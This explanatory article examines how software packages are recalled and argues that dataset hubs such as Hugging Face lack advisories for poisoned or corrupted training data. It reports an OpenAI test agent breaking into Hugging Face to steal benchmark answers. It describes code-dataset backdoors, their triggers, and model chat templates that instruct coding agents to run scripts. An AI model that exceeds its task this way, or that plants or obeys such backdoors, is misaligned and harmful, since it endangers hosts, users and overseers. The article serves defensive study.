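# Recalling a compromised training dataset: the missing advisory system on dataset hubs

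## How a bad software package is flagged and withdrawn

A dataset hub is a website where anyone can publish and download training datasets, usually alongside models. Hugging Face is the largest. Developers often use these datasets for fine-tuning, in which they take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. A code instruction dataset is a collection of written requests paired with code answers. Fine-tuning on it teaches a model to write code on request, so anyone who can change the pairs can change how the model behaves. Poisoning a dataset means altering its contents maliciously. An attacker can do this to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, a backdoored model might write sound code for months, then leave a security hole whenever a request mentions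 one chosen library. Accidents can also damage a dataset, for instance when a faulty conversion script pairs thousands of requests with the wrong answers. Such a dataset is corrupted rather than poisoned, and the word "compromised" covers both.

Software developers have an established way to recall a compromised package, but nobody has one for a dataset that people have already trained on. A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. It is distributed through a public site called a registry, such as PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python or npm for JavaScript. The packages a program needs are its dependencies. Those packages need other packages, so most programs also have transitive dependencies, which their developers never chose. A bad release can spread through chains of dependencies within minutes. A recall means withdrawing the release, reaching its users and removing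 the fault from what they built.

### From upload to quarantine

One of the better-documented recalls is that of LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a single interface to language models from many providers. Attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and version 1.82.8 soon after. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its release process. The attackers seem to have bypassed that process and uploaded their files straight to PyPI, leaving the public source code untouched. Both versions contained code that searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to a domain the project did not control.

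A recall begins when somebody notices a problem, in this case Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, who was working with Anthropic's model Claude. Claude confirmed in an isolated container that a fresh download contained the malicious file, then suggested reporting it to PyPI's security address (Willison, 2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 13 user reports, the first 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload.

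By 13:03 UTC, the project owner's account had closed the public GitHub issue about the malware as "not planned", and hundreds of bots were filling it with spam. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's account as well. A recall that depended only on the maintainer would have stalled at that point.

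PyPI's administrators can quarantine a project without the maintainer's consent. Quarantine marks the project as potentially harmful and prevents users from easily installing it (PyPI, 2024). It applies to the whole project, including any sound releases, and gives staff time to investigate.

Sources disagree on when the quarantine began. PyPI puts it at 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload, or about 13:11 UTC. *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), by the security vendor Snyk, puts it at about 13:38. According to LiteLLM's notice, the packages were live for only "about 40 minutes", which is almost certainly too short, because PyPI had not yet received its first report by then. PyPI's staff imposed the quarantine, so their figure is preferable.

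In that window users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI infers that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs were unpinned, meaning they requested the newest version rather than a particular one. The inference rests on a rough calculation. LiteLLM averages about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46 per cent of that. One automated build system can account for many downloads, so the download count is not a count of people.

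A faster decision to quarantine a package does not necessarily speed up its recall. When attackers compromised a second package, telnyx, in the same campaign, reports from trusted reporters triggered the quarantine automatically, but it still came 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload.

### Withdrawing the release

Quarantine is temporary, and the next step depends on how dangerous the release is. For an ordinary bug, a maintainer on PyPI can yank the release. Installers then skip it by default, but projects pinned to that exact version can still fetch it, so their builds don't break. The closest equivalent on npm is deprecation. The maintainer attaches a message to a version, and the installer prints it as a warning, but the version stays available.

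Neither will do for malware, since a project pinned to the bad version would go on installing it. Such releases have to be deleted. By 16:00 UTC LiteLLM's team had worked with PyPI to delete both versions, according to LiteLLM (2026), and by 20:15 PyPI had lifted the quarantine. (FutureSearch wrote that the versions had been "yanked", a common loose use of the word.)

The attackers' access also has to be cut off when malicious releases are deleted, or they can publish more. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how attackers published two sets of malicious releases of the Python project Ultralytics in December 2024. They published the first by tampering with a cache in the project's build process, and the second by using an old upload token that nobody had revoked. Versions 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were removed from PyPI.

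The procedure on npm looks much the same. GitLab's *GHSA-fw8c-xr5c-95f9* (2026) records that on 31 March 2026 attackers used a maintainer's account to publish versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 of axios, a popular library for web requests. Both versions pulled in a hidden malicious dependency called plain-crypto-js. npm removed both releases within about three hours. It also replaced plain-crypto-js with a security placeholder, according to the security vendor Endor Labs (2026).

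### The advisory and its record

Deleting a file does nothing for people who already have it. They need an advisory, which is a public, machine-readable notice that names the faulty package, its affected versions and what users should do. The Python community's advisory database published one at 16:15 UTC on the day of the attack (reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2*, 2026). GitHub published its own, rated critical, at 14:25 UTC the next day (copied in GCVE's *GHSA-5MG7-485Q-XM76*, 2026). With an ordinary flaw, by contrast, the finder usually tells the maintainer in private, the maintainer prepares a fix, and the advisory and the fix appear together.

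Each advisory has an identifier, so that everyone can tell which fault it describes. The best-known scheme is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in which authorised organisations assign the numbers. For example, CVE-2026-35029 identifies an ordinary flaw in LiteLLM, a missing check on who may use an administrative function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) lists it next to the matching GitHub identifier, which starts with GHSA. A recall doesn't require a CVE number, and neither the Python nor the GitHub advisory gives one for the March malware. The malware is listed as PYSEC-2026-2 in the Python database and MAL-2026-2144 in a collection of malicious packages, and GitHub and Snyk each have their own number for it. CIRCL's *MAL-2026-2144* shows that an automated analysis had flagged version 1.82.8 for running commands associated with malicious behaviour. The GitHub record links to the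 Python one but does not list it as an alias, so a tool that relied on the alias field alone would treat them as two separate incidents.

Software can only act on these notices if they share a format. Google (2021) argued that a precise common format would make automation easier and let users of open-source software know when a fault affects them. The result was the OSV (Open Source Vulnerability) format. Chang and Catlin (2023) explain in *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format* that older standards had to serve a broader range of software and fitted open-source projects badly. OSV identifies faulty code as developers already do, by package version or by the commit hash that labels each saved state of a code repository. By May 2023 it had 18 participating ecosystems and 44,000 advisories. The *OSV Schema*, kept by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), now lists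 PyPI, npm, Android and the Linux kernel, but no dataset hub.

The fields that matter most for a recall are few.

| Field | What it holds | Value for the March malware |
|---|---|---|
| id | identifier of this notice | PYSEC-2026-2 |
| aliases | identifiers of the same fault elsewhere | MAL-2026-2144 |
| package | registry and package name | PyPI, litellm |
| introduced | first bad version | 1.82.7 |
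| last_affected | last bad version | 1.82.8 |
| fixed | first version free of the fault | (absent) |
| versions | the bad versions, one by one | 1.82.7, 1.82.8 |

A program can use the versions listed in a record to check whether a given version *v* is bad. If the record has a fixed version, *v* is bad when introduced ≤ *v* < fixed. If it has only a last affected version, *v* is bad when introduced ≤ *v* ≤ last_affected. The sample record in OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* is for Buildah, a tool for building containers. It gives 0 as the introduced version and 1.25.0 as the fixed one, so every release before 1.25.0 is bad.

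### Matching the record against a project

The other half of the comparison comes from the project's lock file, where the installer records the exact version of every package the project uses, including transitive dependencies. According to PyPI, a proper lock file must also contain a hash of each package, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the package changes, so that an installer can refuse a file that someone has swapped. A list of only names and versions, such as the output of `pip freeze`, does not give that protection.

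A scanner such as OSV-Scanner can then automatically read a project's lock file, look up each package name and version in the database, and report any version in a range listed as affected. GitHub runs a similar service, Dependabot, which uses GitHub's advisory database and alerts the owners of affected projects. Commercial vendors also notify their own customers. Snyk did so with a banner in its product and an email.

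GitHub published its advisory on the LiteLLM malware more than 22 hours after both versions had been removed. An alert based on it could notify people who had already installed the malware, but it came too late to prevent any installations.

PyPI estimated that nearly half of all installs were unpinned, and an automated build that fetches the newest version and then discards its environment may leave no lock file to check. LiteLLM's notice therefore included scripts, contributed by its users, that searched the logs of past build jobs for "litellm" next to either bad version number. By default, the scripts covered jobs between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. According to PyPI, the malware remained available until about 13:11, so anyone who ran a script without widening the window could have missed about 27 minutes of installs.

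### Where package recalls fall short

A project's owner can dismiss an alert or may have abandoned the project years ago, and no registry can make anyone update.

Updating the package may not be enough. The LiteLLM malware copied credentials, and removing the package did not make them safe again, so the advisory told users to revoke and replace every credential the malware could reach. In August 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Malware can also hide its traces from the matching tools. United Nations University (2026) warned that after the axios attack, the malicious dependency's folder would look entirely clean and npm's own audit command would not reveal the compromise.

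Quick detection does not guarantee quick removal. On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. According to LiteLLM (2026), the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0, so the valid signature did not protect users. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security firms spotted the release within six minutes, but it stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC.

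PyPI advises setting installers to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. A three-day wait would have blocked every malicious LiteLLM release described here. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so Dependabot skips the wait for those by default.

### What the process depends on

Even with these gaps, the procedure works well enough to be worth copying, and it rests on four conditions.

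A package needs a stable name and version. "litellm 1.82.7" refers to the same release for everyone, and after the March attack LiteLLM could publish a list of clean releases going back to 1.78.0, each with its hash and the source code it matched. LiteLLM also distributes ready-made container images, but their "latest" label points to whichever image is newest. During the October attack, it pointed to the malicious image from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. A user who knows only that they run "latest" cannot tell whether they were exposed.

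Each project also needs a list of its dependencies, so that a notice about one package can be matched to the projects that contain it. Lock files provide this list. Without them, people search old build logs, which is slow and error-prone.

Someone must have the authority to issue the notice. In March, the maintainer could not do so because the attackers appeared to control the maintainer's account. The Python advisory credits McMahon as reporter, Mike Fiedler of PyPI as coordinator and a third person as analyst. Their notice mattered in practice because scanners already read the database in which it appeared.

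Finally, users need a fixed version to move to. The March advisory lists none, and at first LiteLLM could only direct users back to 1.82.6 or earlier. It released a clean new version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Reverting was acceptable because installing the older version replaces the bad code, though it doesn't undo the theft of any data the malware had already taken.

Which of these four does a training dataset have?

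## What dataset hubs do when a dataset is found to be compromised

A dataset on Hugging Face clearly meets one of the four conditions because it has a stable name and version. The site keeps each dataset in a repository and gives every saved state, or revision, its own commit hash, so people can specify exactly which data they mean. Hugging Face can also take a dataset down without the owner's consent, much as PyPI's staff can quarantine a package. But as of 16 November 2026, there is no sign that it publishes advisories about compromised datasets or alerts people who have already downloaded them. Its safeguards mostly apply before a download, and most look for malware.

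### What the scanners look for

Hugging Face shows the results of several automatic checks on the files people upload.

| Check | Method | What it can find | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | compares files with signatures of known malware | known malware, risky code in some model files | visitors to the repository |
| Pickle import scan | lists the functions a file would import | code that runs when a model loads | visitors to the repository |
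| JFrog | analyses code inside model files | malicious behaviour in models | visitors to the repository |
| VirusTotal | looks up the file's hash | files already known to be malicious | visitors to the repository |
| TruffleHog | searches for keys and tests them | working passwords, tokens and keys | the uploader, by email |

Every commit triggers a malware scan, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A badge appears beside each file within a few minutes. A file without a badge may still be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed. If the scanner flags any file as unsafe, the repository shows visitors a warning.

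The pickle scan addresses a weakness in pickle, a common model format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. One kind of instruction imports a function by name and another calls it. An attacker can therefore write a file that imports Python's `exec` function and uses it to run a string of code as soon as somebody loads the file. The scanner reads the instructions without executing them, lists the imports and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the method isn't foolproof and that the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

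*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) supports that warning. The security firm uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository, and the scanners missed it. The file used an import that could replace the intended model with one controlled by an attacker. Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning describes ClamAV as unable to catch pickle exploits, but Cisco has since extended ClamAV to detect risky code in two common model formats, .pt and .pkl.

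Code inside a model file isn't always malicious, so JFrog's scanner also analyses what the code would do before flagging it, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains. The scanner examines only model files.

In October 2025 Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a service that pools malware analyses. VirusTotal (2025) announced that the results would cover datasets as well as models. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025), a post on Hugging Face's blog, says that VirusTotal was now continuously scanning more than 2.2 million public repositories, but the mechanism it describes is more limited. When somebody opens a repository page, the site looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's database and shows a verdict if VirusTotal has already analysed an identical file. Hugging Face doesn't send the file itself, which protects users'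 privacy but leaves new files, and known malicious files that someone has slightly altered, without a verdict.

TruffleHog looks for secrets that uploaders have left in their files by mistake. When it finds a key that still works, Hugging Face emails the uploader, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*. So the site can already alert individual users to scan results, but this email goes only to the uploader, not to people who downloaded the file.

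### Why a poisoned row passes

Apart from the search for secrets, these checks are meant to catch files that could harm the computer that opens them. A poisoned row is ordinary text in a format such as CSV or JSON, so opening it does not harm the computer. The harm comes later, when training adjusts a model to produce answers like the one in the row.

Suppose a row in a CSV dataset contains a request for a Python function that runs a system command, and an answer that passes the user's text straight to the operating system. ClamAV compares files with malware signatures, and it is unlikely to have one for a careless line of Python that is common in legitimate programs. The pickle scan doesn't apply to CSV files. VirusTotal has no verdict on the dataset because the file is new.

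A scanner could instead search the answers for insecure code, and it would probably catch that row. It would also flag datasets that include insecure code on purpose, for instance to teach a model to recognise it. Someone would then have to judge whether each flagged answer was sabotage, a teaching example or ordinary bad programming. VirusTotal is developing Code Insight, which uses language models to explain what code does. Such a tool might help, but it would need to read the rows, and Hugging Face sends VirusTotal only hashes.

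Accidental corruption can be even harder to detect. When a dataset pairs requests with the wrong answers, every answer may still be good code, so a scanner that examined only the answers would find nothing wrong.

A file that passes the scans is labeled "Safe" in the repository's file list, as is a CSV file in Guardrails AI's *content-moderation* dataset. The label means only that the scanners found no malware. A visitor could easily take it to mean that the data is safe to train on, which the scanners don't test.

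The warning on a repository also disappears once the owner removes the suspicious file. Hugging Face advises owners to do this, after which the repository "will appear back as safe." Someone who downloaded the file the day before could return to the page and find no warning. A package advisory, by contrast, stays in the database after the registry deletes the release.

### Reports and removals

Since the scanners don't assess training data, a person has to notice the problem and report it. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user opens a menu on the repository's page, chooses a reason and writes a description. The reasons are an ethical issue, a legal issue, a repository that doesn't work, or "other". A user would presumably report poisoned data under "other" and a corrupted dataset under "not working".

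The report opens a public discussion, which appears in the repository's community tab with a flag beside it, according to Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub*. Later visitors may see the report before they download the dataset, but it also alerts the uploader, who may be the attacker. If the report describes the trigger, strangers can use that trigger to exploit any model already trained on the data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an email address for security concerns, which would suit a suspected backdoor better than the public form.

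Hugging Face's content policy gives it grounds to act on deliberate poisoning. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a ban on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Such content is subject to immediate action. According to ConductAtlas' summary, the company can remove or disable it and suspend the account, and an uploader who disagrees can complain by email. A dataset built to make models write backdoored code plausibly falls under the ban. The ban does not cover accidental damage, so withdrawing a dataset damaged that way would probably be up to its owner.

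### Malicious models in 2026

Two cases from 2026 show what can happen after somebody finds a malicious repository. Both involved models that carried malware or harmful instructions, and neither involved a poisoned dataset.

On 7 May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released in late April. It copied the model's description page almost word for word but added an instruction to run a file, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS. On Windows, loader.py fetched and ran a program that steals information from the computer, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

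The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Its counter showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer called these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated" in a statement reposted by longform.social, so the true number of victims is unknown. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same download count in its headline without that qualification. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* reports that the repository has since come down. In a post on its own site, HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run either file on Windows to assume that the machine was compromised, but only people who follow security news were likely to see the post.

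In November the research group malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that all five used GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file can include a chat template, a small script that the software running the model applies to every prompt.

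An account called Mir2k had published two of the models, with 1,946 downloads between them. Each file had a Windows program attached after the model's weights, where the software running the model never reads it. On 26 November the account changed the chat templates so that the models began every reply with a command. Pasting the command into PowerShell, a Windows command line, would extract and run the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had 482 downloads in total. Their templates instructed AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user's message contained the words "What is".

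Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert, and all five models were still online on 27 November. malspark's headline figure of more than 2,400 victims counts every download as an infection, but loading the files did no harm by itself. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November also lacked the instruction that set the trap, so a useful notice would have to specify which revision a user had.

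The advice again came from outside the hub. malspark published detection rules and a free scanner, and ThreatRoundup told users which files and folders to look for on their computers. Someone who has trained a model on poisoned data has no equivalent check. The backdoor is spread through the model's weights, and deleting the dataset does not remove it.

### An unverified account of a poisoned code dataset

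The closest example for a poisoned code instruction dataset is Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, a first-person account from May 2026. It deserves caution because Vechron is a little-known website, the dataset's page is gone, and the picture with the article is an AI-generated mock-up, according to its caption.

The author claims to have uploaded a dataset called code-instruct-cleaned-v2 in October 2025, with its description and tags copied from a popular dataset. Of its 1,050 Python examples, 50 (just under 5 per cent) contained a backdoor. In those examples, the function `run_command` would execute its second argument as a system command if the input contained "// TODO: fix". The author also planted a particular GitHub username in the poisoned examples. If a model later produced that name in its code, the author would know that it had trained on the dataset.

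Monthly downloads rose from 120 in October to a peak of 720 in January, and the monthly figures add up to the stated total of 2,400. In April 2026 the author reported the dataset through Hugging Face's security form, identifying the exact rows. Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours, and the page then returned a "not found" error. When the author asked whether the company could notify the people who had downloaded it, the company replied, "We don't have a mechanism for that." The author is the only source for that quotation.

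Hugging Face does scan datasets for malicious code, contrary to the author's claim. Its malware scanner covers every file, and VirusTotal's results have included datasets since October 2025. The documentation is consistent with a narrower claim, that these scans don't examine what a model would learn from the rows. The author also couldn't find a way to view sample rows before downloading, but dataset pages have a Data Studio tab for browsing their contents.

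The author also claims that any model trained on the dataset would learn the backdoor, but doesn't report training one and admits to not knowing whether anyone else did. The download count doesn't show this either, because some people who downloaded the data may never have used it. Fifty examples might be enough to implant a backdoor, or the clean data might dilute their effect too much, especially if a developer mixed the dataset with a much larger one.

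The most alarming claim is that loading a dataset runs code by default, through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The author gives no demonstration, names no version of the loading software and didn't use this route in the attack. A dataset did run code on Hugging Face's own servers in July 2026, but that doesn't establish what happens on a user's computer. The claim remains unproven, but the poisoning method doesn't depend on it, because harmful rows would pass through even a loader that runs no code.

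### The search for an advisory system

The reported answer about notification fits Hugging Face's own documentation. Its contents list includes pages on malware, pickle and secrets scanning, two outside scanners, moderation, notifications and webhooks (automatic messages between programs), but none on advisories or recalls. The list is fairly recent, since it includes trusted publishing, a way to upload without a stored password that the company introduced for its repositories on 8 June 2026.

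The entries described here from the changelog, where Hugging Face announces new features, also introduce no advisory feed, public notice of removals or message to past downloaders. Entries from January and February 2026 cover storage, evaluation results, blog drafts and computing jobs. Those from March and April include a tool for attaching datasets to a computer as if they were local folders, and support for uploading AI agents' logs. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) for late May and June announces new filters, accounts for automated programs and a feedback form. On 16 November, the newest entries in the *Changelog* were about search, passkeys, outside collaborators, 3D files and filtering by author.

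This is good evidence that Hugging Face had not launched a prominent recall system by that date, but it doesn't prove that the company never warns anyone. A changelog covers new features, so it might not include private warnings that staff sent to users after a serious incident. The finding also doesn't apply to other dataset hosts, such as Kaggle, ModelScope and Zenodo, which have their own procedures.

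Hugging Face has some of the parts a notice would need. It can email a user automatically when TruffleHog finds a working key. Its Python library can report a file's security status, and NewReleases' *huggingface/huggingface_hub v0.26.2* records an update that added a status for whole model repositories. A training script could in principle read such a status and stop if it had changed. For poisoned data, though, somebody would first have to set the status by hand, because the scanners wouldn't set it.

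### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's own systems. This raised a different worry, that an intruder could have altered public datasets without their owners' knowledge. The agent had been given a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, and Hugging Face believes it broke in to steal the solutions. OpenAI (2026) later described the pre-release model involved as an internal research prototype, which it had since deactivated.

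The agent got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, and this one exploited two flaws in that process. One let the agent read files on the server, including secret keys, and the other let it run its own code. The attack didn't require anyone to train a model on the dataset, so this wasn't a poisoned dataset in the sense that matters for a recall.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (applications that people host on the site). It promised to contact affected parties directly and advised all users to replace their access tokens. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* noted that the company had not published the technical traces that would help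 others look for the same intruder. A reader asked under the disclosure whether there was a feed for notices of future incidents, but no answer appears below the question.

A fuller account followed on 28 July. Willison (2026) called it "extremely detailed" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from 9 to 13 July. According to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agent accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. The company concluded that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

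These findings are reassuring, but they depend on what the investigators could examine. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no database writes from the servers it checked, which doesn't show that the agent was never able to write to the database. The July disclosure also doesn't describe how public datasets were checked. A user who needs certainty about a particular dataset could compare its current files with a copy from before 9 July, if anyone has kept one.

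## Establishing what was altered, in which versions and copies

Comparing a dataset with an old copy can show that it has changed. Whoever responds to a report of bad data also has to find out which rows changed and in which revisions, whether the change can harm a model, and who else has published the same rows.

In this invented example, a code instruction dataset on a hub has 80,000 rows. In revisions 3 to 6, 250 of those rows (0.31 per cent) differ from their versions in revision 2. The altered requests all mention the same little-used Python library, and the altered answers all switch off certificate checking, so the resulting program would accept an impostor's server. Somebody has since merged the altered dataset into a 1,000,000-row mixture (a dataset assembled from several others), and somebody else has published a random 10 per cent sample of it. A user notices three of the altered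 rows and reports them.

### Sabotage, accident or bad code

Three bad rows could come from sabotage, a faulty script or ordinary bad programming. Public code has many security flaws, so a dataset collected from it will contain some. These flaws vary in kind, and they usually date from the first upload or arrive with new rows. In the example, 250 existing rows changed at once and all gained the same flaw, which ordinary bad programming doesn't explain.

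Accidental damage tends to follow a mechanical pattern. A conversion script that shifts answers by one line pairs every later request with its neighbour's answer, and a script with a length limit cuts every long answer at the same point. The publisher can often confirm the cause by rerunning the old script and reproducing the damage. A script error would be very unlikely to affect only the requests about one library and still produce working code.

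Deliberate poisoning usually makes a model produce a flaw only under certain conditions. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, distinguish backdoors from trigger-free poisoning, which pairs ordinary requests with a flawed answer. A model trained on such pairs produces the flaw whenever it is asked for that kind of code. In their example, the poisoned model writes code for Flask, a Python web framework, that calls the template library Jinja2 directly instead of using Flask's own function. Both versions display the page, but the direct call bypasses Flask's protection against malicious scripts in a visitor's browser.

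A responder could easily mistake such a row for a bad coding habit. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for trigger-free attacks on instruction data, calls the poisoned pairs "indistinguishable from benign instruction and response pairs", but this is part of its definition of the attack, not a test result. Counting how often a pattern appears in each revision may help when the individual rows look innocent. If the direct call appeared in 2 per cent of Flask answers in one revision and 40 per cent in the next, someone would have to explain the jump.

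A backdoor's trigger may not be a suspicious word. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, used code formatting instead. When the developer's existing code followed a chosen formatting style, their models wrote vulnerable code, in up to 95 per cent of cases for one weakness. Otherwise the models behaved normally. A search for odd phrases would find nothing in such data, but comparing the formatting of flawed and sound rows might reveal the trigger.

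Some owners sabotage their own data to deter people from training on it without permission. *Train in Vain* (2026) tests a way to do this while keeping the code functional. Fine-tuning the code model StarCoderBase on data with 1 per cent poison left it about as good as before. So a rightful owner who deliberately altered a dataset wasn't necessarily planting a backdoor.

To establish whether someone hijacked the publisher's account, the responder needs records of logins, new access tokens and uploads from unfamiliar addresses, along with the publisher's description of what happened, because the dataset's rows can't show this. The hub holds most of this evidence. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, warn that standard security practice doesn't adequately cover insiders, or outsiders with spoofed credentials, who modify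 existing datasets. If the account was hijacked, the responder should also check every other dataset that account could edit.

The responder can warn users before settling the motive, as long as the harmful revisions are clear.

### Dating the change

The responder first compares the hashes of whole files to quickly find which ones differ between revision 2 and revision 3. A file's hash also changes when the same rows are saved in another order or with different compression, so the responder then hashes each row separately to check whether any rows changed.

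In the example, assuming no duplicate rows, revisions 2 and 3 share 79,750 row hashes, and each has 250 that the other lacks. Repeating the comparison shows that the 250 new hashes in revision 3 also appear in revisions 4, 5 and 6. The responder now has the first and last bad versions, which a package advisory would also give, and a list of the exact rows.

The commit history makes these findings hard to fake. Hugging Face's repositories use Git, a version-control system that calculates each commit's hash from the files, author, date, message and previous commit's hash. Altering revision 3 later would change its hash and the hash of every revision after it, which a user who had recorded one of the old hashes could notice. The recorded date is weaker evidence than the hub's upload logs, because the person making a commit can set the date and the author's name.

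All of this requires the old revisions, and outsiders lose access to them if the publisher or the hub deletes the repository. Vechron's account of a poisoned code dataset is hard to check partly because the dataset's page is gone.

Rewriting the history can destroy the same evidence even if the dataset's page stays up. Hugging Face's Python library has a function that squashes a branch's history into a single commit, and an owner may use it just to tidy up a repository with hundreds of small commits. Afterwards the dataset appears to have only one revision. A user who trained on revision 4 can see that its hash is no longer in the history but can't tell whether that revision contained the altered rows.

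Hugging Face's library keeps downloads in folders named after the commit hash, so a user's computer may still hold a revision that the hub has lost. It would be safer for the hub to save a private copy of every revision before removing a dataset. It could then publish hashes of the altered rows, so people could check their own copies without the hub spreading the harmful text.

If the history is gone but an old clean sample remains, a statistical comparison might help. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that effective poisoning must leave a detectable statistical difference from the clean data, and provide a test for it. The test is guaranteed only to do better than guessing. On a set of traffic signs, its false negative rate was 1.2 per cent higher than that of the best existing method, and its false positive rate was 0.4 per cent lower. The experiments used images, and it is unknown whether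 the test would find 250 altered rows of code.

### Integrity checks and their limits

A commit hash covers the files in a repository, but some datasets contain only links to files elsewhere. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that when a web domain in a list of image links expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on, even if the list has not changed for years. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60.

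"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes that a dataset's maintainer hash every item on first collecting it and publish the hash beside the link. The downloading program then hashes whatever it receives and discards the item if the two values differ. Six of the ten datasets studied in the paper adopted the scheme, which works only if the program makes the comparison. Two older face datasets already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

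The hash check also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset's original 2018 download, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A resized or re-encoded image fails the check just as a malicious replacement does. Hashes that tolerate small visual changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass them.

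A matching hash shows only that an item hasn't changed since the maintainer hashed it, so it can't reveal poison that was already there. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its articles. If an attacker vandalises an article just before the snapshot reaches it, the saved copy can keep the vandalism even after an editor repairs the live page, and a hash taken from that snapshot would match the vandalised text. They estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of the English documents if nothing else, such as a limit on the number of edits, had stopped the attacker.

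The scheme assumes that the maintainer is honest and that nobody has tampered with the list. In the invented example, someone with access to the publisher's account altered the rows, so every download of revision 3 would match its published hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of datasets' contents and hashes, similar to the logs that record website certificates. An attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account could then not give different data to different users without leaving a trace. The log could also help date a change after a repository had disappeared, though it wouldn't show that the change was harmful.

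### Finding the copies

A copy on the same hub may have a new name, a new owner and no link to the original. The simplest way to find one is to hash the rows of other datasets and look for matches. If the responder finds the hashes of all 250 altered rows in the mixture, it almost certainly contains those rows. But even a small edit changes a row's hash, so the responder should remove differences in spacing before hashing, and hash the request and the answer separately so that an edit to one doesn't hide a match in the other.

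MinHash can find rows that are similar but not identical. It treats a text as a set of short overlapping pieces. Take two requests:

- A: "write a function that reads a file"
- B: "write a function that opens a file"

Each request contains six pairs of neighbouring words. The two requests share four pairs ("write a", "a function", "function that" and "a file") and have eight distinct pairs between them. Their similarity is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs, which is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5.

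Calculating this for every pair of rows in two large datasets would take too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function gives each piece a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The smallest of the eight numbers is equally likely to belong to any of the eight pieces. The two texts have the same minimum only if that piece is one of the four they share, which happens with probability 0.5. With 128 hash functions, the minimums would agree about 64 times.

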